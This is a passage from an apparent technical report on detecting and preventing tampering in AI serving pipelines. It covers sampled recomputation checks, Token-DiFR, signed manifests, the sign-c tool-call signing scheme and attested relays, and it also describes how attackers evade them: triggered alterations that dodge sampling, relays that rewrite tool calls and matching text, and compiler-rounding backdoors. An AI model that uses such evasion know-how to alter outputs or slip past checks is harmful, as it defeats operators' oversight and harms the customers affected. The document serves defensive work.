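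If the operator checks a random share s of the traffic and the attacker has altered k outputs, the check misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^k. If the operator checks 1% of traffic and the attacker alters 20 outputs a day, the chance of detection is 18% after one day and 95% after 15 days.

| Share of traffic checked | Detection after one day | Altered outputs needed for 95% detection | Time needed for 95% detection |
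|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 299 | 15 days |
| 5% | 64% | 59 | 3 days |
| 10% | 88% | 29 | 2 days |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | When the first altered output is checked |

The total amount of traffic doesn't appear in this formula, so twenty altered outputs are as easy to detect among 200,000 as among 2,000 if the operator checks the same share. An attacker is harder to detect when they alter fewer outputs. If they need only one fraudulent approval, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of catching them.

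The insurer has little reason to sample when checking its threshold step, because comparing 200,000 scores with a cut-off takes an ordinary computer less than a second. The main demand is storage, which at 2 kilobytes per claim is about 400 megabytes a day. Sampling makes more sense for steps that take a lot of computation, such as a safety filter that is itself a large model.

### Conditions for a valid recomputation check

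The record has to come from a point before the replaced step. If the calibration step has been replaced and the operator records only its result, the log contains the false score of 0.42, which a trusted threshold step correctly turns into "reject". A check that takes the "delivered" output from the gateway's log also misses any changes made by later components, so the insurer should take that output from the payment system.

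The replaced step must also be unable to alter the record. Otherwise, it could change the stored raw score from 0.80 to 0.30 so that the rejection looks correct. The model server should therefore send its record directly to storage where later components have no permission to change or delete it.

If the operator checks only a sample of claims, the attacker must not be able to predict which ones. Otherwise, the attacker could design the replaced step to leave those claims unchanged and alter others. The checking system can prevent this by choosing claims at random after the recipient has received the outputs.

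The trusted copy has to match the version that was supposed to be running at the time. If the insurer changed its cut-off on Tuesday, checking Monday's claims with the new value would produce false alarms. The trusted copy must also come from a separate, verified source. If both copies come from the same compromised package, they will produce the same wrong answer.

Finally, the step has to give the same result from the same information. A threshold, lookup table or tool-call parser normally does. If a step depends on the clock, an account setting or earlier requests, the operator can reproduce its result only by recording those values too. For a sampler, the operator needs the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws.

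### Checking a language model's sampler

Samplers are also difficult to test because the model's raw output is so large. Llama 3, an open-weight model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and computes a score for each of them at every position. At two bytes per score, the scores for a 500-token letter would take up about 128 megabytes. It is usually more practical to store the prompt, the tokens and the seed, and rerun the model to get the scores.

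The other difficulty is that running the model again may not give exactly the same scores. Computers round their arithmetic results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which changes with the type of processor and the number of other requests in progress. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even though the sampler always chose the highest-scoring token. Requiring an exact match would therefore cause many false alarms.

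Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token is from the one that a trusted sampler would have chosen. Many serving programs draw a token by adding random noise, generated from the seed, to each token's score and then picking the highest total. A tester who knows the seed can reproduce the noise. For the delivered token t and the tester's own choice t̂, the gap is

gap = (s_t̂ + τ g_t̂) − (s_t + τ g_t)

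where s is the model's score, g is the noise and τ is the temperature. Suppose "approve" has a score of 2 and noise of 0.3, while "reject" has a score of 1 and noise of 0.5. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.3 and 1.5, so an honest sampler picks "approve". If the recipient got "reject", the gap is 0.8. Without the seed, the tester would know only that "reject" had a 27% chance and could draw no conclusion.

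The tester runs the model once over the whole recorded answer, which is faster than generating it again. One mismatched token doesn't disrupt later comparisons, because the tester calculates each later score from the recorded tokens. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest systems. They average the score gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the normal range for trusted systems.

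One test of Token-DiFR used a fault that resembles a replaced sampler. For 1% of tokens, the faulty sampler chose uniformly at random from the most likely tokens, using the top two in one version and the top 32 in the other. Token-DiFR detected both versions with Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, the average gap couldn't distinguish the two-token version from harmless differences between processors, but a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps could.

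Such faults also happen outside experiments. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that prevented the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, even though some users who wrote in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A malicious sampler that altered only a few chosen answers could be harder to notice.

The experiments don't show how well Token-DiFR would detect such a sampler. The faulty sampler in them made random errors throughout its output, whereas a triggered one might alter a single answer in 10,000. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and caution that a passing result applies to the batch as a whole, not to each answer. Because averaging could hide a single changed word, an operator looking for replaced steps should also examine the largest gap in each answer, although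 nobody appears to have measured how many false alarms this would cause.

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so customers can use it only for open-weight models. It also requires the seed and the exact sampling procedure. If the insurer's logits processor changes the scores to enforce a letter format, the tester has to apply a trusted copy of that processor too.

At a temperature of zero there is no random noise, so a customer can test an open-weight service without a seed. But a dishonest service could behave correctly only at that setting. The trigger condition would then be a nonzero temperature, which this test never uses.

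A second method in the same paper, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It needs only two tokens to detect a model reduced to 4-bit precision, while Token-DiFR needs about 300. But it checks only whether the model's calculations match the recorded text, not whether the sampler chose that text properly. A replaced sampler would pass this check because the calculations would still match the text, whichever tokens the sampler picked.

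### Comparing large sets of answers

A customer who has neither the weights nor any internal records can still compare the answers of two services statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the service under test. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character, and then calculate

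D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the tested set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, D should be close to zero. The tester can check whether a larger value could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two sets and recalculating D.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as lower numerical precision or an added watermark, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, and each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

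The test examines the delivered output, so it can detect a sampler or filter that changes many answers, but it isn't suited to rare changes. If a step alters one answer in 10,000 at random, a sample of 250 has only a 2.5% chance of containing an altered answer, and one altered answer would hardly change the averages. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on three unofficial resellers of model access, cautions that a pass doesn't certify a service, because the result covers only the sampled answers.

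Luo and colleagues argue that such tests also miss a relay that alters a tool call and then has the model rewrite the surrounding text to match. The text comes from the right model, so its style and word frequencies look normal, and a test that compares only text ignores the tool call. This is a good objection to testing text alone, but their broader claim that detection after the fact can't distinguish altered answers from genuine ones goes too far. The rewritten text is the model's answer to the relay's prompt, not to the user's. If the provider had recorded the original answer, comparing the two would reveal the change.

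### How much substitution an accuracy test misses

Wu and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of the accuracy test they used on relays. They collected real answers from two official models and three cheaper ones, then mixed them in known proportions. Each simulated relay answered 25 questions five times. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination and counted how often the test flagged a difference.

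| Official model | Cheaper substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |
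| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 10% of answers are replaced, the result ranges from 0.0% to 94.6%, depending on the two models. The test detects a substitute only if the substitute answers many of the questions wrongly. GPT-6 Luna has more recent knowledge than GPT-6 Astra, so questions about recent events don't distinguish them. A relay could therefore replace a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's and still pass the test 96% of the time.

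These figures are probably optimistic. Wu and colleagues chose the questions partly because the same cheaper models had failed them, and reused those failures in the simulations. They had at most three answers per question from each substitute. Each simulation also involved only one test, whereas a study of many relays needs a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. When they compared official answers with each other, the test raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulations for either model, but these simulations also reused a small set of answers.

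The insurer's trigger rate is 1 in 10,000, so even 10% replacement is 1,000 times more frequent. At the insurer's rate, a test of 125 answers has about a 1% chance of including an altered one. A single extra error would not be evidence of alteration anyway, because the official service's accuracy varied between collections, from 95.2% to 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra. An accuracy test is therefore a reasonable way to look for a relay that sells a cheaper model, but it would almost never detect a relay that changes one chosen answer.

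### What each method examines

The main difference between the methods is whether they check the delivered output or only the model's computation. A method that checks only the computation can give a perfect result even when a later step alters the output the recipient gets.

| Method | What it examines | What the tester needs | Use against a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | Delivered output, on test requests | A trusted copy of the whole pipeline | Works for common field values with enough tests; fails for secret values |
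| Recomputation check | Delivered output, compared with the recorded raw output | A protected record and a trusted copy of the step | Finds any altered output that it checks |
| Model Equality Testing | Delivered answers to chosen prompts, as a group | Answers from a trusted copy of the model | Very unlikely to notice |
| Wu and colleagues' accuracy test | Delivered answers to chosen questions, as a group | Access to the official service | Very unlikely to notice |
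| Token-DiFR | The model's computation and the sampler's choices | Weights, seed and sampling procedure | May find an altered answer that it checks; no test with triggers |
| Activation-DiFR | The model's computation only | Weights and records from the model server | Misses a replaced sampler |

What Token-DiFR can detect depends on where the tester gets the tokens. Tokens recorded at the model server can reveal a replaced sampler, but not a gateway that edits the answer later. If the tester instead converts the delivered text back into tokens, later edits can show up as large gaps, but legitimate edits, such as masked names, would show up too. Using Token-DiFR to test the sampler and a recomputation check to test all later steps distinguishes sampler changes from later edits.

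The insurer could apply this division to its claims assistant. It could recheck the tool-call parser on every answer, since the parser takes little compute and the tool call sets a payment. It could rerun the language model with the recorded seeds for perhaps 1% of answers, though a rare change in the sampler might then take weeks to find. The privacy filter and the letterhead step are ordinary software, so the insurer could recheck both on every letter.

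None of this works for requests that go to the outside relay, because the insurer has no record of what the model produced before the relay handled it. That leaves only black-box and statistical tests, which could reveal a relay that regularly substitutes a cheaper model but can't rule out one that alters a payment only when a particular name appears in the claim.

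## Checking that the installed components are the approved ones

A recomputation check finds an altered output only after a replaced step has produced it. An operator can stop the replaced step from running by comparing everything installed on the output path with reviewed and approved copies. The inventory lists the components to compare.

### Pin versions by hash

If a dependency list gives only a package's name, the installer uses whatever version the package index offers that day. Adding a version number narrows the choice, and adding a hash restricts it to known files. Python's standard installer, pip, has a mode that rejects any package without a listed hash, including packages that other packages depend on.

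Operators also need to pin container images and model repositories to exact versions. When LiteLLM's "latest" and "main-stable" tags pointed to a malicious build in October 2026, an operator who had specified an earlier image by its digest would have kept getting that image. On Hugging Face, operators can request an exact revision of a repository, so that the publisher's later changes don't reach the server until someone has reviewed them.

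### Review each step and sign it with its configuration

A reviewer can start by asking what information the step needs. The insurer's threshold step needs only a score and a cut-off. If it also reads the garage code or the date, the author should be able to point to a written business rule that requires that input.

The reviewer then signs the approved files, but if each one is signed separately, someone can replace a file with an older version whose signature is still valid. Suppose the insurer used a cut-off of 0.7 last year and approved 0.5 after recalibrating its scores. Someone could put the old threshold file back, and the claim that scored 0.62 would be rejected. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends a single signed manifest that lists the hash of every file in a model. The signature counts as valid only if all the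 files match. If the manifest also has a release number, the server can refuse a complete but outdated set.

With OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. As of May 2026, the latest version of the OMS software library was 1.1.1, released in October 2025. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels it alpha software.

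A long-lived signing key is itself a target for theft. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, instead offers short-lived certificates tied to a person's or a build system's account. It records each signing event in a public log that accepts additions but no changes, so a company can watch for signatures its staff didn't make.

### A correctly signed model with an unsigned threshold

OMS can cover any file, but a team may sign only the folder that its training process produces. The insurer's manifest might then look like this, with shortened hashes:

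```
release   claims-model 14
signer    model release team

claims-model/model.onnx     sha256  5f1c...
claims-model/weights.bin    sha256  a97e...
claims-model/config.json    sha256  03d4...
```

The server also has files that this manifest doesn't list:

| File | What a change could do | Result of the model's signature check |
|---|---|---|
| postprocess/calibration.csv | Turn a raw score of 0.80 into 0.42 | Pass |
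| postprocess/threshold.json | Move the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 | Pass |
| postprocess/decide.py | Reject claims from one garage | Pass |
| gateway/callbacks/letter.py | Rewrite letters to chosen customers | Pass |

The check correctly reports a verified model in every case. The insurer can close the gap by confirming that each file in its inventory appears in a signed manifest, either the model's own or one for the whole release.

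### Record how each component was built

Build provenance is a record of who built a component, by what process and from what inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), currently at version 1.2, is the main framework for it and has three build levels. Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service, which protects against tampering during the build.

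SLSA version 1.2 added a separate track for source code. According to SLSA's *What's new*, level 2 of that track covers the history of changes, and level 3 covers the continuous enforcement of technical controls. SLSA's *Tracks* also describes two draft tracks, one for the machines that run builds and one for third-party dependencies.

Provenance helps only if the operator decides in advance what the record must contain and rejects anything that doesn't match. A rule requiring provenance from LiteLLM's normal build would have rejected the malicious March packages, which apparently bypassed that build. The October version came out of the normal build, so it would have passed a signature check. A provenance check could have caught the lookalike repository if the record listed the source the build fetched, but not if it named only the project that started the build.

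A bill of materials is a simpler document that lists the components in a product. The two common formats are SPDX (recent versions include 3.0.1) and CycloneDX (1.7). Sigstore's Cosign tool works with both. After the March compromise, a team could have learned from such a list that it had LiteLLM installed, even if it had never chosen it.

Guidance from the G7 governments sets out seven groups of information for AI systems. Cyber Security News lists them as metadata, models, performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and datasets. No group is specifically for post-processing, so the insurer would have to deliberately add its threshold and calibration files.

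### Refuse to start if anything differs

The server should recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest before it loads anything. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking the files right after download and again just before loading them from disk into memory. The second check matters because files can change after the first, as the diffusers flaws showed.

The check also has to specify whose signature it expects. Anyone with a suitable account can create a valid Sigstore signature, so a check that accepted any signer would also accept an attacker's signature. IBM's instructions for verifying its Granite models specify the required signing identity and the version of the verification tool. They also exclude certain Git files from the check. It is reasonable to exclude files that the server never loads, but the check should cover everything on the output path.

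On Kubernetes, an admission controller can refuse to start a container whose image lacks an approved signature. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 of its signing product list both such a controller and AI model signing as technology previews, which Red Hat doesn't yet support for production use. An image check also misses anything the container downloads after it starts, which often includes the model and its configuration.

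Checking takes little time for most files. At 1 gigabyte a second, hashing a 140-gigabyte language model takes over two minutes, while a threshold file takes a fraction of a second. Hashing large files in portions lets several processors share the work. A bigger problem is an outage when someone makes a legitimate change and forgets to update the manifest, so the insurer should keep the last approved release ready to run.

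### Allow only listed plug-ins and callbacks

A server can load an extra file even when the hashes of all known files match. Before startup, the operator should therefore check that an approved list includes every plug-in that installed packages declare, every callback in the gateway's configuration, and every Python startup file. If any of these is not on the list, the server should not start.

LiteLLM's guardrails need separate handling because an administrator can add one while the gateway is running. The operator can block console uploads and add guardrails only as part of a signed release. If that is impractical, a scheduled job can export the stored code and compare its hash with that of the reviewed copy.

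A list of permitted programs needs to specify each program's exact file and arguments, because names alone are too loose. LiteLLM restricts which programs an administrator can start as tool servers, but Obsidian Security got around the restriction in version 1.88.0 by using a permitted program that can run other commands.

### Separate writing from deployment

The engineer who writes the threshold step shouldn't be able to deploy it alone, and the account that deploys it shouldn't be able to edit it. The deployment system can enforce this by accepting only releases that a second person has signed. Neither the engineer nor the deployment account should be able to change the list of accepted signers.

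This protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen account, but not against someone with several engineers' tokens, like LiteLLM's October attacker. Requiring the approver to press a physical security key for each release would have made the stolen tokens less useful. Temporary exceptions, like the one LiteLLM had made that week, need an expiry date and the same review as permanent rights.

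### Repeat the check while the service runs

Files can change after a server starts, and Triton's polling mode loads the changed files automatically. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* recommends verifying hashes at every load and reload. Between loads, the operator could check the small post-processing files every minute and the weights once a day.

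A separate machine with its own credentials should compare the results with the manifest. Otherwise, someone with full control of the gateway's server could edit both the callback and the program that checks it. A compromised server could still report false hashes, so it is safer to read the disk from outside the server or regularly replace the server with a fresh copy of the approved image.

### Which routes the controls close and what they cost

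| Control | Access route it closes | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes for packages, images and repositories | An unreviewed malicious release or a moved tag | Someone has to review each update, and security fixes arrive later |
| Signed manifest that includes configuration | Write access to model or configuration storage | A new signature for every change, even to one cut-off |
| Provenance check | A package uploaded outside the normal build, and some builds from the wrong source | A hosted build service and an up-to-date record of what to expect |
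| Refusal to start | Edited files on a server | Seconds or minutes per start, and occasional outages from mistakes |
| List of plug-ins and callbacks | Code added through a gateway's console or declared by a package | A release for each new plug-in |
| Separate rights | One stolen engineer account or one insider | A second person for every release, including urgent ones |
| Repeated check | File changes after startup | Disk reading, a separate machine and staff time for alerts |

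Checking package and image hashes is the easiest first step, and it would have blocked both LiteLLM compromises for any operator who had already pinned a clean version. None of these controls covers an outside relay.

### Approved code can still be malicious

All of these controls depend on careful review, because a signature shows only who approved a file. Anyone who reviewed LiteLLM 1.107.0 carelessly and then pinned its hash would have kept installing the malicious version.

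Automated scanners may miss a replaced threshold step because they look for dangerous operations, such as opening a network connection or running a system command, and the step needs neither. For example, the insurer might have a legitimate rule that claims above €10,000 need a score of at least 0.7. An attacker's rule could apply the same cut-off to claims from one garage. Both rules make a comparison and then choose a cut-off, so a scanner couldn't tell them apart without information about the insurer's policy.

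Isolating guardrail code from the rest of the server doesn't solve this either. LiteLLM originally screened guardrail code in its test tool against a list of forbidden patterns, but the security firm X41 D-Sec found a way around the list. In April 2026, LiteLLM replaced it with a restricted version of Python. This can block a guardrail's access to files and the network, but guardrails are meant to change text, and a malicious one can do that without access to either.

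Chat templates have the same problem. Software that confines templates has fixed an earlier flaw that let them run arbitrary code on the server, but Fogel and colleagues point out that fully patched systems remain vulnerable to their attack. A hash comparison would reveal the altered template if an approved original existed. But model developers typically release full-precision weights, which volunteers convert to GGUF, so the developer may never have published a GGUF file to compare with. An operator can avoid relying on volunteers by converting the developer's signed files in-house.

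### A checked model can change when compiled

Many teams compile a model for their hardware after checking it. The compiler reorders the model's arithmetic to make it run faster, which can change the rounding and therefore the last digits of the results.

*ImpNet* required a modified compiler, but *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used official compilers and put the attack in the model's weights. Compiling ordinary models changed their scores by less than 0.000001 and changed none of their decisions on 100 sampled inputs. The researchers then trained models in which such a small difference could change the decision. A trigger pattern in the image pushed certain internal values close to a threshold, and rounding in the compiled version moved them past it. The rest of the network gave the attacker's answer only when those values had crossed the threshold.

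The tests covered six image classifiers and three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime), each run on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked at least 99.88% of the time in 32 of the 36 combinations and about 97% of the time in the other four, all with the same model. The paper's summary gives the success rate as 100%. On ordinary images, the compiled and original versions agreed at least 99.91% of the time.

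Chen and colleagues also designed an attack on one model to work in only one setup. The trigger worked 99.79% of the time after PyTorch's compiler compiled the model for a graphics processor, but stayed at chance level in the other five setups. A team that tested the original file, or a version compiled for different hardware, would not have found the attack. In three models, further training on clean data reduced the attack's success rate to between 4.78% and 24.43%, which was still above chance.

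The researchers then examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, none known to have been tampered with. In 31 of them, they found patterns that made the compiled model choose a different answer from the original. They had searched for images on which the model's two highest scores were almost tied, so that a tiny change could reverse their order. Most ordinary inputs don't produce such close scores. In an untampered model, a change in the sixth decimal place wouldn't alter the outcome for the insurer's claim with a score of 0.62.

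This attack is a backdoor under the definition used here because the raw output is already wrong. File checks can miss it because the approved weights, the official compiler and every signature can all be genuine. The operator should therefore hash and test the compiled file as well as the original. Rerunning a sample of recorded requests on the uncompiled model would also reveal any differences in output for those requests, though each rerun would be slower than the original run.

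### Intact files and altered memory

A running process uses copies of its files in memory, so an attacker who can change that memory doesn't need to change the files on disk. In October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated this on an NVIDIA computing platform by changing a model's weights in memory, according to Scripps News, which carried CNN's report. One altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

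The attacker needs network access to a server's data processing unit, a small computer that handles tasks such as networking, or to its baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets staff manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. The attack then takes less than a minute. Eclypsium altered weights, but access through the data processing unit also allows changes to code in memory, so an attacker could replace a post-processing step the same way.

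NVIDIA replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Two outside experts found the work credible, and one of them, Joe FitzPatrick, described the attack as fundamentally the same as others in which a device reads or writes memory directly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about novelty, and an operator still needs to know whether the protections are on.

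Attackers could realistically get the access that the attack requires. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass the login on a widely used type of management controller. That June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, a 2026 talk, Lyakhov of Eclypsium described getting past the startup protection on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 data processing unit and attacking the server's memory from there.

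The main precautions are to keep both small computers on a restricted management network, update their software and limit which parts of memory each device can reach. These take staff time, and some updates require a restart. NVIDIA also sells a monitoring service, DOCA Argus, that examines a running server's memory. It runs on BlueField hardware, so it would be a poor defence against someone who had already taken over the BlueField unit.

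Rowhammer attacks can also change memory, by reading some cells so often that neighbouring ones flip. NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting memory, which reduces performance by about 10% according to Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*. But TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* describes GPUThor, a University of Toronto technique that defeats error correction on four of NVIDIA's workstation cards and can give an ordinary program full control of the machine. On one card it also forced a reset every two hours, which an operator would probably notice. The attacker has to run a program on the card first, so the insurer can reduce this risk by not sharing its graphics cards with anyone else's software.

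## Proving to the recipient that an output was not altered

Someone who receives an answer through an outside relay can't inspect the files on the relay's servers the way an operator can inspect its own. The recipient needs evidence that comes with the answer and that no service along the way can forge.

An encrypted connection doesn't prove that the answer is unaltered, because the relay decrypts the provider's answer and encrypts it again for the insurer. The insurer's software can confirm only that the answer came from the relay, which could have altered it.

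A digital signature suits this setting better than encryption or screening, because a relay can read a signed message but can't change it unnoticed. Encrypting the whole exchange between the insurer and the provider would prevent edits, but it would also hide the model name, which the relay needs to forward the request. Screening answers for suspicious content is a poor substitute. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the altered code looked like ordinary code, and the best detector caught 30% of the altered APPS programs and 9% of the altered Django fixes, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

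### Signing an action at its source

In sign-c, a scheme by Luo and colleagues, the provider signs part of each response and a small program on the user's machine checks the signature. The signature covers only the finish reason, which agent programs use to decide whether to continue, and the ordered list of tool calls, each with its identifier, name and arguments. The idea comes from DKIM, a standard that lets an email domain sign messages before servers outside its control forward them.

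Honest relays often rearrange fields or add spaces, and a signature over the exact bytes would reject their answers. sign-c therefore converts the tool calls to a standard form, κ, before signing. The provider signs

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

where s identifies the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request, c is the set of tool calls with the finish reason, and H is a hash function. The checking program calculates b again from the request it sent and the answer it received. It lets the agent act only if the result matches and the signature is valid.

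Suppose the model approves a payment of €1,800 on claim 4471. These are three versions of the tool call that could reach the insurer:

```
original     {"id":"call_7","name":"set_payment","arguments":{"claim":4471,"euros":1800}}
reformatted  {"name": "set_payment", "id": "call_7", "arguments": {"euros": 1800, "claim": 4471}}
altered      {"id":"call_7","name":"set_payment","arguments":{"claim":4471,"euros":8100}}
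```

In a standard form with a fixed field order and no optional spaces, the first two lines are identical, so they have the same hash. The third line has a different hash, and the relay can't sign it without the provider's private key.

A relay could also save a genuine signed payment and deliver it again later. The session, turn and request in b prevent this:

| What the relay delivers | What the checking program finds | Result |
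|---|---|---|
| The original call | Everything matches | Agent acts |
| The reformatted call | Everything matches | Agent acts |
| The call with €8,100 | The hash of the action differs | Rejected |
| A genuine call saved from an earlier turn | The turn and the request hash differ | Rejected |
| The original call without its signature | The signature is missing | Rejected |

The last row works only if the checking program already knows that this provider always signs. Otherwise, a relay could delete the signature and make the answer look like one from a provider that doesn't sign. The program can get the provider's public key and signing policy directly from the provider's website, or the software's publisher can build them into a signed installer. Neither method works if the relay's operator controls it. For example, a user who installs the checking program from the relay's download page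 may get the relay's key instead of the provider's.

A relay can still refuse to forward an answer, but then the user notices that something is wrong. The checking program also signs each outgoing request, so the provider can reject one that a relay has altered. In some of the experiments on agents, altering requests was as effective as altering answers.

### What the sign-c tests covered

Luo and colleagues installed sign-c on the same relay software they had used for their attacks. On the AgentDojo tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, sign-c reduced the relay's attack success rate from 74.6% to zero. It also rejected all 353 altered APPS programs and all 58 altered Django fixes that the researchers replayed. Under attack, the agent completed 80.9% of the users' own tasks, compared with 87.2% without an attack, possibly because a rejected answer can interrupt a task.

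The added work took a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time of almost 18 seconds. For a model that answered in one second, the same work would add about 0.3%.

There were no false rejections among 694 unaltered responses, but the test covered only rearranged fields and changed spacing on one relay program. Luo and colleagues didn't test streamed answers that a relay had reassembled, or answers converted from one provider's format to another's. The insurer would need both tests before relying on sign-c, since the insurer's gateway software exists largely to give many providers one common format.

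Ordinary text stays unsigned, so in the insurer's case sign-c would protect the tool call that sets the payment but not the letter to the customer. A relay could change "we will pay €1,800" to "we have rejected your claim" without invalidating the signature. Some agents also run code they find in the text of an answer, and for these the provider would have to extend the standard form to cover that code. Signing all the text would protect both the letter and the code, but in the tests it caused false rejections whenever a relay reformatted the prose.

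### How attestation works

sign-c depends on the model provider's cooperation. With attestation, the relay's operator can supply the evidence instead.

The operator runs the relay program in an enclave, a protected environment whose memory even the machine's administrator can't read or change. When the enclave starts, the platform calculates a hash, called the measurement, of the loaded program. It then signs a statement containing the measurement with a key that the client can trace to the platform's maker. The client compares the measurement with the one it expects.

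A valid measurement isn't enough, because a dishonest operator could show the client a genuine statement from one enclave while a different program handles the traffic. The client therefore sends a fresh random number, which the enclave includes in the statement to show that it is new. The enclave also includes a hash of the current connection's certificate, which ties the statement to that connection.

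Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is malicious. A relay with a malicious step can also run in an enclave and get a valid attestation statement. Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it builds into a program with the stated measurement.

### AEGIS, a relay that can only forward

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a relay designed around this limitation. The enclave contains as little as possible: the code that ends the client's encrypted connection, the code that forwards requests and answers unchanged, and a fixed list of permitted destinations. User accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay outside, on a server the operator controls. That server can choose a destination from the list by name but can't supply its own address, and it receives only encrypted text and usage figures.

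A program on the client's machine checks the enclave before sending a request. It verifies the platform's signature, the measurement, the random number and the connection's certificate, and confirms that debugging is off. If any check fails, the program does not send the request. Other attested gateways let clients check a signature after the answer arrives, by which time the gateway has read the prompt.

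The client builds the published source code to get the expected measurement. The operator must also record each release in a public, append-only log, so it can't secretly give one customer a different version.

AEGIS's trusted code is 851 lines long. By Xie and colleagues' broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and OpenGradient's open-source gateway has 10,434. The gateway also runs in an enclave, but it converts content there. To test whether the shorter code was practical to review, the researchers planted ten faults in it, one at a time. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. The researchers call this a pilot, and it doesn't show that a reviewer would find a trigger condition that a skilled attacker had tried to hide.

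Xie and colleagues ran four attacks on an ordinary relay and on AEGIS: rewriting a tool call, swapping a package name, making such changes only under a trigger condition, and searching traffic for secrets. All four worked on the ordinary relay and failed on AEGIS. The trigger condition makes no difference on AEGIS because the client has checked which code handles its traffic, so it doesn't need to catch that code altering an output. This is the main advantage over black-box testing, which can miss a dormant trigger no matter how many requests the tester sends.

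AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code running outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave's protection accounted for about 2 milliseconds of the delay. AEGIS added 52 milliseconds to a 1-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request. Opening a session added another 12 milliseconds. In tests with three real provider interfaces, all 100 requests to each succeeded.

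The design doesn't cover everything:

- It excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which infer an enclave's secrets from signs such as timing or memory use.
- It assumes an honest provider. If the provider has a replaced step of its own, AEGIS faithfully forwards the altered answer.
- The operator can still see the size and timing of each piece of a streamed answer. Earlier research has reconstructed text from such patterns, and a relay's operator is well placed to do so.
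- The enclave accepts any provider certificate that a recognised authority has issued, so someone who compromised such an authority could impersonate the provider.

### When the output is supposed to change

AEGIS can guarantee an unaltered answer because it never needs to alter one. The insurer's own output path, however, includes a privacy filter that masks names in the letter and another step that adds the letterhead. Wu and colleagues note that relays may also change content for ordinary reasons, such as converting formats. If the provider signed the raw letter, the customer's copy would fail the signature check every time, even if no one had tampered with it.

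The simplest fix is to sign after the last step, but that signature also covers whatever a replaced step has done. Suppose the insurer's approved threshold step would return "approve" for a claim. An attacker's replacement recognises the garage code and returns "reject", and a signing service at the end of the path signs that word. In the notation used earlier,

z′ = a(y, c)

σ = Sign(z′)

Verify(z′, σ) = valid

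even though z′ differs from the honest result g(y, c). The payment system confirms the signature and rejects the claim. The signature is correct, since the signing service really did sign "reject".

Including the raw score in the signed message doesn't help if the replaced step supplies the score, because that step could supply a false one. The model server would have to sign the score and the claim number before any later step runs. The payment system could then apply its own approved calibration table and cut-off to the signed score. This recomputation check happens before the decision takes effect and suits a threshold well. It doesn't suit the privacy filter, because the customer would need the unmasked letter to check the masked one.

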